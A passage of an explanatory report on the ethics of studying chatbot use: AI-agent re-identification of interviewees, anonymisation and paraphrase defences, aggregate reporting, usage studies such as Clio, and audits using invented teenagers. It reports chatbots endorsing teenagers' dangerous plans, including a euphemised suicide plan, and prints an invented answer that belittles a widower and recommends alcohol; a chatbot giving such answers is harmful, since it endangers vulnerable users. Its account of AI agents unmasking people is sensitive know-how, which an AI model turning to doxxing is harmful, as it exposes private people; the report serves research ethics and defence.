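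Exposure could harm these people. Some had doubted their own technical skills or criticised collaborators, and some had described uses of AI that an employer or journal might not allow. The risk of re-identification grows with time, because a scientist who described unpublished work becomes easier to find once that work is published.

Li asked Anthropic to withdraw the dataset, at least temporarily, and to ask participants for consent again. The company replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January 2026 it had clarified the dataset's description but taken no further action.

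Consent is a serious defence of publishing the interviews, since adults may choose to speak publicly. It is a weaker defence if participants misunderstood the risk, as some probably did. The full consent process is not public, and the script for the general workforce included an assurance that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. The scientists would also have found it hard to follow the advice about identifying information, because the interviewer asked for the kind of detail that linked them to their publications. They also could not consent on behalf of the colleagues they criticised. Anthropic's reply shows that it had permission to publish, but not that participants knew how easily a stranger could identify them.

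A team planning a similar release can warn participants that AI search tools may identify them even without their names. The team can also show participants the redacted transcript and let them withdraw before publication.

Under the GDPR, whether a person is identifiable depends partly on the cost and time needed to identify them. These searches cost 50 cents and take four minutes per attempt, so a team would struggle to argue that nobody is likely to try. SACHRP, the US advisory committee, had similar doubts about treating text without names as unidentifiable.

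### Why AgentDoxx identified far more people

Real transcripts don't come with a record of who the speakers are, so researchers can't tell how many people an attack has missed. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) avoided this problem by building 822 synthetic interviews around real people whose identities they knew. These people had all introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives, and had linked to a public web page.

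A language model extracted facts from those pages and wrote a synthetic interview with each person about using AI at work. The researchers then removed names and other direct identifiers. When 30 people tried to tell a sample of these interviews from real Anthropic interviews, they were right 49.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

The study tested 15 configurations of AI models. The best five named the right person in 47.0–48.3% of the interviews. Without web search, three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, named the right person in 15–28% of the interviews from what they had learned in training. Taking down a web page would therefore not fully protect the person it describes. Two of the five best configurations used open-weight models, so an attacker does not depend on a company that might block the request.

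Some occupations were much riskier than others. Counting only confident answers, the models identified 51% of professors on average, but 6% of actors. A professor's university, field and publications together point to one person, while a film's credits list many actors.

Wen and Li also examined all 1,250 real Anthropic interviews and found 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. Several differences help explain why this rate is so much lower than 48%.

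The people in AgentDoxx were easier to find than the workers Anthropic interviewed. Everyone in AgentDoxx had described themselves online, and more than two in five were journalists, filmmakers or company heads. There is probably little public information about many of the workers.

The synthetic interviews also contained more searchable facts. The model wrote them from web pages, and about half the facts it extracted appeared in the finished text. A real interviewee may talk mostly about things that are not online.

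The researchers counted successes more strictly in the real data. In AgentDoxx, an attack succeeded if any of the names it returned was correct. For most of the real interviews, the same person had to come up in at least three of four runs, at least twice with high confidence. This rule removes many false matches, but it also discards a correct name that a model found only once. The real-data test also relied mainly on a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini.

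The 3.4% figure is therefore the better guide to a mixed group of professionals, though it is probably too low because it leaves out people a stronger model could find. The AgentDoxx figure is more relevant to people with a large public record. A team that interviews ten professors about chatbots should assume a stranger could identify several of them.

Wrong identifications also do harm, because they attach somebody's debts or illness to a stranger. They are most common when few writers can be found. Suppose a team releases 10,000 chats, and only 100 of the writers have a public profile that a search could match. An attacker correctly identifies 50 of those, gives no answer for the other 50, and wrongly names someone for 1% of the remaining 9,900. That produces 50 correct names and 99 wrong ones.

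Attackers can reduce such errors by acting only on confident matches. In Wen and Li's tests, this raised the share of correct names from 18–45% to 89–97% for the six strongest configurations with web search. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into earlier and later posts and tried to pair them again. Even when only one user in 10,000 had a match to find, the attack found about 9% of these matches, and nine out of ten of its pairings were right. A dataset can therefore endanger a few people even if almost everyone in it is safe.

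### How well changing the text works

Wen and Li tried several defences on 143 of their synthetic interviews. They chose only interviews that at least one model had already identified, so the rates below are higher than for the full set. Each rate is the average across 12 model configurations.

| Defence | Interviews identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar terms | 62.0% |
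| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that earlier attacks suggest are risky | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Instructing the attacking model to protect privacy | 21.6% |

Name-masking software is the usual tool for preparing chats for release, but one attacker, the model Kimi K3, still identified 85.3% of the masked interviews. The combined figure for all attackers may be higher. Masking fails because ordinary phrases without names contain much of the identifying information.

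False details worked better, stopping every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews. Some models identified the contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors and relied on the details that were still true. False details can also distort an audit's findings. If a team changes a user's age from 15 to 19, a chatbot's dangerous diet advice may look acceptable. Changing a town or an employer is usually safer, provided the report discloses the change.

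The privacy instruction produced the lowest average, but it is the least useful of these defences for a published file because someone who wants to identify a writer can leave it out. Even with the instruction, three of the 12 configurations identified 48–58% of the interviewees. When models withheld a name, they had already found it during their search 37% of the time, and 58% of the time they still described the person, in terms that might include an employer and a specialism.

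Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, tested rewriting guided by a simulated attacker. Their system, AURA, works in four steps:

1. A model with web search lists the details in a transcript that could help someone to find the speaker.
2. A model rewrites the text repeatedly until another model can no longer infer those details, or until it reaches a set number of rounds. The passages that changed become blanks.
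3. A model writes several possible replacements for each blank and leaves the rest of the transcript alone.
4. The simulated attacker and a separate check for lost content score each version. The system chooses the safest and uses lost content only to break ties.

The team tested AURA and other methods on 53 real Anthropic interviews that they had already linked to a person or a small group. Three AI models then tried to re-identify the speakers. The team measured what each method preserved by counting how many combinations of facts about the speakers and their views a reader could still recover.

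| Method | Identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with a short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier attacker-guided rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, looking for unusual details | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Differential privacy, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

Differential privacy adds random changes so that the output reveals very little about any one part of the original. It has a mathematical guarantee, which AURA lacks, but its strongest setting made the interviews useless. At the weakest setting tested, it kept 59.3% of the information and the attackers identified 4–10 speakers. AURA kept more information than that and generally protected privacy better.

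The more detailed rewriting instructions protected people less than the short instruction did, apparently because they also specified what to preserve. AURA's advantage came mainly from looking for unusual details in each interview. When it looked for only eight standard attributes, such as age and occupation, attackers identified 3–14 speakers.

These results support attacker-guided rewriting over name masking for any real chat or interview a team intends to release, but rewriting doesn't make the release safe. Seven of 53 is 13%, and even zero of 53 would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing a release against several attackers and telling participants about the remaining risk.

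Such a test is itself risky because it may send private text to an AI company and distinctive details to a search engine. If it succeeds, the team also creates a new record of who said what. A team should run the model on its own computer where possible, plan the test with its ethics board and avoid keeping the names it finds. Lermen and colleagues took a similar precaution in their main tests by avoiding truly pseudonymous accounts. They either attacked Hacker News and Reddit profiles whose owners' identities were already public or split one user's posts in two.

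### Restricting access, or not releasing the text

Controlled access leaves the text intact but limits who can read it. Fucci and colleagues, for example, release their Wikipedia dataset only on request. A stricter arrangement keeps the text on the research team's server, where outsiders can run analyses but take away only the results.

Wen and Li withheld the AgentDoxx interviews and answer key, and are designing a hosted service on which others can test models. Li and colleagues also withhold the evidence that identified the 53 speakers. Neither team measured how much protection restricted access gives. It makes casual searches harder and lets the team stop someone who misuses the data, but an approved researcher can still recognise a neighbour in the data or lose a copy of it.

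Withholding the text protects people best, as long as the team keeps its own copy secure. Lermen and colleagues note that earlier research on supposedly anonymous tables reached much the same conclusion, and argue that researchers should now reconsider releasing free text too. They doubt that AI companies can reliably block re-identification attacks, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

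Withholding donated chats prevents outsiders from checking the work. Auditors can partly address this by releasing their synthetic prompts and scoring guide. An independent researcher could also visit, rescore a sample of the chats and publish the level of agreement with the original scores. Published counts can still expose people when groups are small, so they also need a minimum group size.

### Whether disguised quotations can be traced

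Many teams don't release their source texts but quote a few users to illustrate a problem. If a quotation comes from a public forum, a reader can search for it online and may find the author's account, with years of other posts. A quotation from a private chat is harder to trace this way, unless the chat has leaked or is part of a public dataset. The facts in it can still identify someone.

In *Don't quote me*, Ayers, Caputi and colleagues (2018) reviewed health studies that used Twitter posts and found that 72% quoted at least one tweet. Searching for the quoted words led to the tweet's author 84% of the time. Direct quotation remains common. *Reporting of Ethical Considerations in Qualitative Research Utilizing Social Media Data* found that, of 76 health studies that reproduced social media users' words, 52 quoted them exactly and 24 paraphrased them.

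*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, the 2026 study of teenagers' Reddit posts, paraphrased its quotations so that readers could not easily find the original posts by searching for exact phrases. It also left forum names out of its results. An appendix lists the 260 communities the researchers collected posts from, but such a long list helps a searcher little. The search may be narrowed more by the letter after each quotation, which shows whether the teenager was discussing Character.AI, Replika, ChatGPT or Janitor AI.

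*Caught in a Mafia Romance* dealt with a harder case, a small forum where people described themselves as addicted to chatbots. The researchers combined its posts with posts about addiction from larger forums, 830 in all, so that readers could not assume a quotation came from the small forum.

Paraphrasing a post often fails to hide its source. Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, tried to find the original posts behind 22 published reports. Reagle found sources for all three reports that used exact quotations and for 11 of the 19 whose researchers said they had reworded theirs. The search located the posts behind 38 of the 41 exact quotations and about 40% of the reworded ones.

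Some of the failures were careless. One team added a single adjective to a 20-word phrase, another changed only the punctuation, and several left exact quotations in the paper by mistake. In one group, each author seems to have assumed another had done the paraphrasing. Other teams reworded the quotations adequately but revealed the thread's title, or the forum and year, which left few posts to search.

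Researchers may not realise that they have failed to disguise a quotation. In *Reddit masking interview with Meredith Meacham*, a researcher who studies stigmatised drug use learned that somebody had located 10 to 12 of the quotations she had slightly altered. She had thought they were successfully disguised.

Reagle also found posts that users had since deleted, because an outside archive had kept copies. Quoting a post can therefore draw attention to something a person has tried to withdraw. *Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media* suggests checking before publication that every quoted post still exists and removing quotations of any that don't.

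More careful rewording helps. In *Spinning words as disguise* (Reagle and Gaur, 2022), 18 people, many of them researchers, each disguised three fictional Reddit posts. Google searches found the originals for seven of the 54 versions, or 13%. Two commercial rewriting programs did about as well, with three of 20 versions traceable. Replacing several distinctive words and rearranging the sentence worked best, but some of those versions could still be traced.

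These tests predate AI agents that can search by meaning and try many queries, so the rates are probably higher now. *Towards Effective Paraphrasing for Information Disguise* (2023) describes a program that looks for paraphrases that lower the original's rank in a search by meaning. The researchers tested it on a research system because Google limits automated searches. Its success there does not establish that it would work against Google or a current AI agent.

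### What paraphrasing costs in accuracy

Paraphrases that are harder to trace are often less accurate. One participant in Reagle and Gaur's study had to disguise a sentence about having no choice but to press a glowing Xbox button to end the madness. The participant's version, "You've got to know when to say No", is almost impossible to trace, but it no longer mentions the game or the button. Another participant cut only the opening words, which preserved the meaning but also most of the searchable text. The rewriting programs also introduced errors, such as changing a person's "boundaries" to "borders".

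Small changes in wording matter especially in a chatbot audit, because readers need to judge whether the answer suited the prompt. Suppose a teenager writes "whats the point of lunch anyway" and the chatbot replies with tips for saving money on food. If the team paraphrases the message as "I often skip lunch", it removes the hint the chatbot missed, and the reply looks merely unhelpful. In a study of how chatbots treat dialect or spelling, any paraphrase would destroy the evidence.

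Readers may also object to invented wording. One researcher told Reagle that an audience of sociologists became upset when they learned that the quotations in a presentation were fabricated to protect their sources. A report should therefore label paraphrases clearly and not put them in quotation marks. The team should keep the originals in a restricted file so that a colleague can check whether the paraphrases preserve their meaning.

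Whoever writes the paraphrase should then try to trace it. Reagle and Gaur provide a script for this, and *Recommendations for the Ethical Disguise of Online Sources* includes a sample spreadsheet. The searches should cover the forum, any archives and Google, with and without quotation marks, and use every clue in the report, such as the year. An AI search tool is also worth trying. The tester should enter the paraphrase, not the original.

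If the exact words are essential, the team can ask the author for permission to quote them. Some people are glad to be named, as were two Reddit users whom one of Reagle's interviewees had identified by username. For posts about self-harm or an eating disorder, even the request may be unwelcome, and a synthetic example that shows the same problem is usually better.

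## Reporting results in aggregate

Researchers report results in aggregate for different reasons depending on whether the users are real or invented. When the records come from real people, a figure such as "310 of 2,000 donors asked about debt" avoids publishing any individual donor's question. When the users are invented, researchers aggregate because a chatbot answers the same prompt differently each time and a summary is easier to read than 1,000 answers.

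Ethics statements often list aggregate reporting as a privacy safeguard alongside the use of synthetic prompts, although an invented 15-year-old user has no privacy to protect. This matters because some rules that protect real users, such as leaving out small counts, can hide the most important results of a synthetic test.

### Small counts, subtraction and noise

Suppose that 60 nurses at one hospital donate their chats, and 12 of them asked about self-harm. A table that splits the 12 by ward, age and gender could identify individuals. The usual safeguard is a minimum cell size, where the team publishes a number only if it represents at least, say, five people. The team should count people rather than chats, because one donor with 40 chats could meet the minimum alone.

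A reader can sometimes work out a number that the team has left blank. If the report says that 12 participants asked about self-harm and that 11 of them were women, the reader can subtract to find that one was a man. If only three men took part, their colleagues can narrow him down to those three. The team can avoid this by leaving out the split by gender or, in a table with more categories, by hiding a second cell so that subtraction gives only the sum of the two hidden numbers.

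Readers can also subtract counts across publications. If a conference paper reported 11 such nurses and the journal article reports 12 after one donor joined late, anyone who knows who joined late can work out what that nurse asked.

Differential privacy deals with subtraction by adding random noise to every count. The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much one person's data can affect what the team publishes. Adding or removing that person can change the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.65 when ε = 0.5. For a simple count of people, a common method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, which here is 2. Noise of that size hardly changes a count of 5,000, but a true count of 1 might appear as 0 or 4, so subtracting one published figure from another gives only a rough guess.

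Each table uses up more of the privacy budget. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) explains that two analyses with a budget of ε each have a combined budget of 2ε. A company with millions of users can work within this limit, but a team with 60 donors would lose most of the detail in its results. For a small study, it is more practical to set a minimum cell size and check carefully that readers can't work out small cells by subtracting one published figure from another.

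### How Anthropic's Clio summarises private chats

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that lets Anthropic study how people use Claude without staff reading the conversations. It has four layers of protection:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted, and has instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters. It discards any cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
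3. A model writes a title and short description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
4. A model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Analysts see the titles, descriptions and sizes of the clusters. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include details that could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15. They estimate that the method costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. A university team with donated chats could afford to use it, preferably with a model running on its own computers.

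To test the protection, the researchers had a model rate 5,000 conversations from 1 (identifies an individual or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. After the first step the share fell to about 1.5%, and no final cluster description scored 3 or below. The rating model had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. But the researchers had invented the private details and inserted them into those examples, so a model may spot them more easily than the unplanned hints in real chats.

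These results are encouraging but are not a guarantee. *Urania* (2025) describes Clio's protection as loosely based on k-anonymity and proposes a system with differential privacy from start to finish, in which a model writes each description from noisy keyword counts without access to the conversations. Knop and Liu report an attack to detect whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. It scored 0.53 against their system and 0.58 against a simplified imitation of Clio, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Because the gap is small and the imitation was deliberately non-private, the test provides little evidence about Clio itself. Stronger privacy settings also produced fewer and less precise clusters.

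In 2026 Anthropic renamed its Clio tool Anthropic Insights and let groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR each use it to study about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the resulting clusters and failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private details from up to 65% of synthetic medical chats in a local copy of Clio, and they argue that Anthropic's audit does not rule out such an attack. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but far too difficult to be worth what they would reveal.

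Anthropic also accepts that readers can work out some hidden counts. If 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, the remaining conversation must show high frustration. The company treats this as a privacy harm only if it exposes something about an identifiable person or group. That rule is reasonable for a random sample of Claude users, since outsiders don't know who is in it, but it would be a poor one for the 60 nurses, whose colleagues may know who took part.

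The protections described here apply to research. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

### OpenAI's ChatGPT study and what outsiders cannot check

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted messages into predefined categories rather than clusters found in the data. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* describes the study's privacy safeguards. Software removed personal details from about 1.1 million conversations, language models labelled them, and the researchers saw only the labels. To compare users by occupation, the researchers used a "clean room", in which an outside company held the data and ran only queries approved in advance. The minimum group size there was 100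 users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

The study classed 49% of messages as asking for information or advice, 40% as requesting a piece of work and 11% as expressing feelings or playing. Fixed categories like these make it easy to compare one month with the next. Clio's clusters can reveal uses that nobody thought to list, but Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters.

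OpenAI has since begun to publish regular figures. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) offers them for download under an open licence. OpenAI says it draws the figures from 100,000 messages a month and adds differential privacy noise. Google has published a similar study, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which covers 15 million interactions.

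Readers outside the company can recalculate a trend from such figures but can't check that the labels fit the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues did test Clio on synthetic chats whose topics they knew. It recovered the right topic for 94% of ordinary chats but only 84% of chats on harmful subjects, which matter most to safety researchers.

Even Anthropic finds errors hard to catch, because nobody reads the underlying conversations. Its partners first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the results with the text. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's data. The company withheld all results for one Oxford question because it suspected faulty wording. It also altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the other clusters in each study. It gave the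 partners its reasons, but they could not check them against the conversations.

An independent set of donated chats shows how much a worldwide average can leave out. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They include uses that OpenAI's broad categories conceal, such as Urdu-English translation in Pakistan and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's "Practical Guidance" category does not separate a question about symptoms from one about religious practice. Self-expression made up roughly a fifth or more of recent conversations in every country, well above OpenAI's 11%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the donors were paid online workers and the study counted whole conversations rather than messages.

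An auditor cannot use either company's study to learn how often real teenagers receive harmful answers. The ChatGPT study left out minors, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Anthropic strongly advises against using its clusters to measure how common a harm is. If a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will name one even where nothing went wrong.

### Two studies of invented teenagers

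Outside auditors can directly study the harmful answers chatbots give teenagers, and they can publish every result because their test users are invented. They choose how much detail to give based on clarity and fairness, as two studies from 2025 show.

In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 15 companion chatbots, which offer an artificial friend or partner, and 10 general assistants. One researcher posed as a teenager in three situations, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use, which produced 75 conversations. Two paediatricians scored the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced each one, and settled disagreements by discussion.

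Overall, 35 of the 75 conversations (46.7%) received the top score for appropriateness, but this rate is not typical of either kind of chatbot. Companion chatbots received the top score in 10 of 45 conversations (22.2%) and general assistants in 25 of 30 (83.3%). The overall rate also depends on how many of each kind the team happened to include. With 10 companions and 15 assistants performing at the same rates, it would have been about 59%.

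The article does not give results for individual chatbots. By contrast, Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, names all ten he tested, counts the failures of each and quotes some of their answers. Clark, a psychiatrist, played three troubled teenagers, each asking for support for two dangerous or unwise plans. He praised the chatbots for being helpful and pressed them to take a clear position. By his count, they endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, or 32%.

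Both of Clark's tables add up to 20. The discrepancy seems to come from the two companion products. He lists five and three endorsements for them in his table, an average of 4, but reports an average of 3.5 in his text. A difference of one endorsement does not affect his conclusion, but readers can find it only because he published the counts for each product and each proposal.

The two headline figures don't show that the chatbots Clark tested were safer, because the two studies defined failure differently. Brewster and colleagues counted any answer below the top score as a failure, even a mediocre one. Clark counted only explicit support for a harmful plan, so a chatbot could give useless advice and still pass.

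### Whether to name the products

Clark names the chatbots, so a parent can use the results. Nomi AI endorsed five of the six plans, while ChatGPT and Gemini endorsed one each. The makers can examine and dispute the claims, and another researcher can repeat the test. When a study reports results only by type of chatbot, the company with the worst companion chatbot can say the result concerns its competitors, and a company with a good one shares the blame.

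Naming the tested models matters less when the research is about a method. Fucci and colleagues identified the four language models in their Wikipedia study only as Models A to D. Readers can still learn which kind of persona gives the best imitation, but they cannot use the study to choose a product or hold its maker to account.

The case against naming products is strongest when each one gave only a few answers. Brewster and colleagues had three conversations with each chatbot. Suppose one chatbot answered appropriately all three times and another never did. By Fisher's exact test, which they used to compare the two types of chatbot, a gap that large would arise by chance 10% of the time even if the two were equally good. Clark put six proposals to each product, which helps only a little. The same test gives 8% for five endorsements against one, and ten products make 45 pairs, so a few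 gaps like this could easily arise by chance.

A single saved answer is enough to prove that a named product gave a dangerous answer on a particular day, but showing that it does so more often than a competitor takes many more answers. A team with small samples can therefore name the products and publish their counts, but should list the products alphabetically and avoid calling any the safest or the worst.

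### How certain a rate is

Clark's 32% would probably have come out somewhat differently if he had run the test again. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the underlying rate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. The Wilson interval works well for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96. For 19 endorsements in 60 trials, the formula gives about 21% to 44%.

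The calculation wrongly assumes that the 60 trials were independent. Each of the ten chatbots responded to the same six proposals, and one was a customised version of ChatGPT, which was also in the sample. Support varied widely between proposals. Nine chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month, and none supported a boy's plan to try cocaine. Six other proposals could have produced a very different total. Clark also chose the chatbots for convenience, which no formula can correct for.

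Repeated prompts cause a similar problem in the study of 1,000 answers. Suppose one of the five chatbots gives 24 harmful answers out of 200, or 12%. If the answers were independent, the usual margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200), or about 4.5 percentage points. But the 200 answers come from only 40 prompts, each sent five times, and a prompt that gets one harmful answer is more likely to get another.

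Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. A correlation of 0 means the repeats are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 means all five answers to a prompt always receive the same score. With a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 200 answers carry about as much information as 67 independent ones, and the margin grows by a factor of √3 to 7.8 points. The team should report 12% with a range of about 4% to 20%.

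A team can therefore reduce the margin more by writing new prompts than by repeating existing ones. Sending each of the 40 prompts ten times instead of five would double the number of messages but reduce the margin only from 7.8 to 7.5 points. Writing 40 more prompts and sending all 80 five times would require the same number of messages and reduce it to 5.5 points.

### What an average can hide

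The 24 harmful answers might be spread very unevenly among the four personas, as in this invented example:

| Persona | Harmful answers out of 50 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15-year-old who skips lunch | 18 | 36% |
| Night-shift nurse in debt | 1 | 2% |
| Widower | 2 | 4% |
| Woman whose former partner turns up at work | 3 | 6% |
| All four | 24 | 12% |

Reporting only the 12% average would hide that this chatbot did badly with the teenager and fairly well with everyone else. The separate rates are less certain than the average because each is based on only ten prompts. With the same design effect, the teenager's 36% has a margin of about 23 points. This uncertainty is a reason to print the margin and test more prompts about teenagers, but it doesn't justify leaving the row out.

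Averages also give every failure the same weight. In Clark's total, supporting a month alone in a bedroom counts as much as supporting a girl's plan to "cross over" and join her AI friends in eternity, which he meant as a euphemism for suicide. Three chatbots endorsed that plan, possibly without detecting the euphemism. A scoring guide with separate levels for unhelpful, harmful and severely harmful answers would let readers see such cases.

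A test may miss very rare answers. If a chatbot gives a severely harmful answer once in 500 times, a test with 200 independent answers will miss it about two times in three, but a million similar messages from real users would produce about 2,000 such answers. A team that finds none should report how many answers it checked and avoid writing that the chatbot "never" fails in this way.

For the same reason, a synthetic test should not use minimum cell sizes. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot find an isolated case of extreme misuse, because it keeps only patterns that many conversations share. Anthropic accepts this limitation to protect its users. If a team removed the one severe answer given to an invented teenager, it would lose that result without protecting anyone.

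### What to publish beside a rate

Readers need to know which product a rate describes and when the team tested it. Clark's comparison table lists ChatGPT and Gemini without a model version or a date, so readers can't tell whether a later update has fixed the fault. A report should give the version the service displayed, the first and last days of testing, the type of account, and whether the team used the public interface or the API. If the provider doesn't disclose the version, the report should say so.

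The result should also come with the prompts and scoring rules, so readers can see that Clark pressed his chatbots for an answer, or that "appropriate" meant the top score of three. If some prompts are too dangerous to print in full, the team can describe them and print the rest.

Agreement between raters shows whether they understood the scoring rules in the same way. Brewster and colleagues' article gives only the scores on which the paediatricians finally agreed, so readers can't tell how often they differed at first. A simple percentage can overstate how consistent raters are, because two people who mark nearly everything as harmless will agree most of the time by chance. Suppose that two annotators each mark 24 of 200 answers as harmful, but only 14 of these are the same. They agree on 180 answers, or 90%, but chance alone would produce about 79% agreement. Cohen's kappa divides their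 agreement above chance by the most they could have achieved above chance, which gives (0.90 − 0.79) ÷ (1 − 0.79), or about 0.53. This is only moderate agreement, so the team should clarify its definition of harm before it publishes a rate.

An entry for this chatbot could then read: "Free web version, model version not disclosed, 2–13 March 2026. Harmful answers: 24 of 200 (12%; 95% interval about 4–20%, allowing for repeated prompts). Severe: 1. By persona: 18, 1, 2 and 3 of 50. Agreement before discussion: 90%, kappa 0.53." The entry takes five lines, and publishing it would not expose a real user.

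## Describing harmful outputs in a publication

Readers who see a results entry such as "Severe: 1" learn that a chatbot gave a severely harmful answer, but they can't judge whether it deserved that label. If the team prints the answer, readers can judge, but the answer may distress some of them, and others may act on it.

### Six levels of disclosure

Suppose the widower persona, who lost his wife three months ago, tells a chatbot that he cannot sleep. The table lists six ways to publish the same mild, invented answer, starting with the most revealing.

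| Level | What the team publishes | What a reader can check | What harm could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | The prompt and the whole answer: "Three months is long enough. Stop being a crybaby and have a couple of whiskies before bed. Alcohol gives you deeper sleep, and your daughter doesn't need to hear about this." | Whether the score is fair | The answer may hurt readers, or they may follow it |
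| Short quotation | The chatbot told him to "have a couple of whiskies before bed". | Some exact words, without their context | Readers may follow the advice or misjudge the chatbot |
| Masked quotation | "Stop being a [INSULT] and have [AMOUNT OF ALCOHOL] before bed." | The tone and the kind of advice | Readers may guess the missing words |
| Paraphrase | The chatbot belittled his grief, recommended alcohol for sleep and discouraged him from talking to his daughter. | Only the team's interpretation | Little for readers; possible unfairness to the provider |
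| Category with a count | "Unsafe health advice: 1 of 50 answers to this persona." | The arithmetic | Almost none for readers, but mild and grave answers look alike |
| Access on request | A category in the paper; the transcript for approved researchers | Everything, if the team approves the request | A leak or misuse; the team may turn critics away |

A short quotation can be accurate and still unfair. If the chatbot had first urged the widower to see his doctor, a reader who saw only the line about whisky would judge the answer too harshly. Paraphrase depends even more on the team's judgement. "Recommended alcohol for sleep" fits the answer in the table, but a careless team might use the same words for an answer in which the chatbot only mentioned that some people drink to get to sleep.

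A team can combine access on request with any of the other levels. For the study of 1,000 answers, it could publish a count and one masked quotation for each category, and keep the transcripts in a restricted file. It should also explain how it chose the quotations. The most shocking answer out of 1,000 proves that the chatbot can fail badly, but one drawn at random from the harmful answers gives a better idea of a typical failure.

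### Kirk and colleagues' guidance

*Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) provides much of the guidance on printing harmful text. NLP, or natural language processing, is the study of how computers handle human language. The paper calls harmful text "sought" if researchers set out to collect it, as in a study of hate speech, and "unsought" if they come across it while working on something else. Sought material exposes people to more harmful text, but they can prepare for it. A chatbot audit can produce both kinds. A team that asks about skipped meals expects some dangerous diet advice, but not a racial slur in an answer about the nurse's debts.

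Kirk and colleagues identify risks to the people harmful text describes, those who collect or label it, and those who read or review the research. Synthetic prompts do not remove the risk to the people described. If a chatbot gives an invented user a racist stereotype, the stereotype still demeans real people.

For publication, they recommend four steps:

- Preview: warn readers clearly, at least a page before the first harmful example.
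- Distance: use few examples, and set them apart visually so that nobody mistakes them for the researchers' own views.
- Disclaim: print the correct information and a reference beside any false claim, and identify where the claim came from if privacy allows.
- Respect: remove identifying details and avoid repeating insulting terms for the people described.

Kirk and colleagues' HarmCheck form has a section for each step and another on how the team protected everyone at risk. They completed it for three earlier studies. One was an audit of an image collection that contained pornography and racist labels. The researchers took turns with the worst material and worked away from shared offices so that nobody else would see their screens. In their paper, they blurred the offensive images and put them in an appendix after a blank page.

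HarmCheck gives reviewers specific points to check, but Kirk and colleagues did not test whether it reduces harm. They describe it as a starting point for discussion rather than a compliance form. They also designed it for datasets rather than live products, so an auditor should add the chatbot's name and the date of each answer.

### What researchers and conferences have added

*The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (Nozza and Hovy, 2022) surveyed 150 papers and found that researchers masked offensive words inconsistently, sometimes even within one paper. Fewer than a fifth of the papers included a warning. Heavy masking can also prevent non-native speakers from working out a word or looking it up. Nozza and Hovy recommend replacing only the first vowel, as in "st\*pid". They released software that does this for 203 terms in five languages and can restore the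 original words.

This method suits insults, because readers need to recognise the word. It would not protect anyone from a drug's name or dose, which a reader could easily restore, so the team has to remove those completely.

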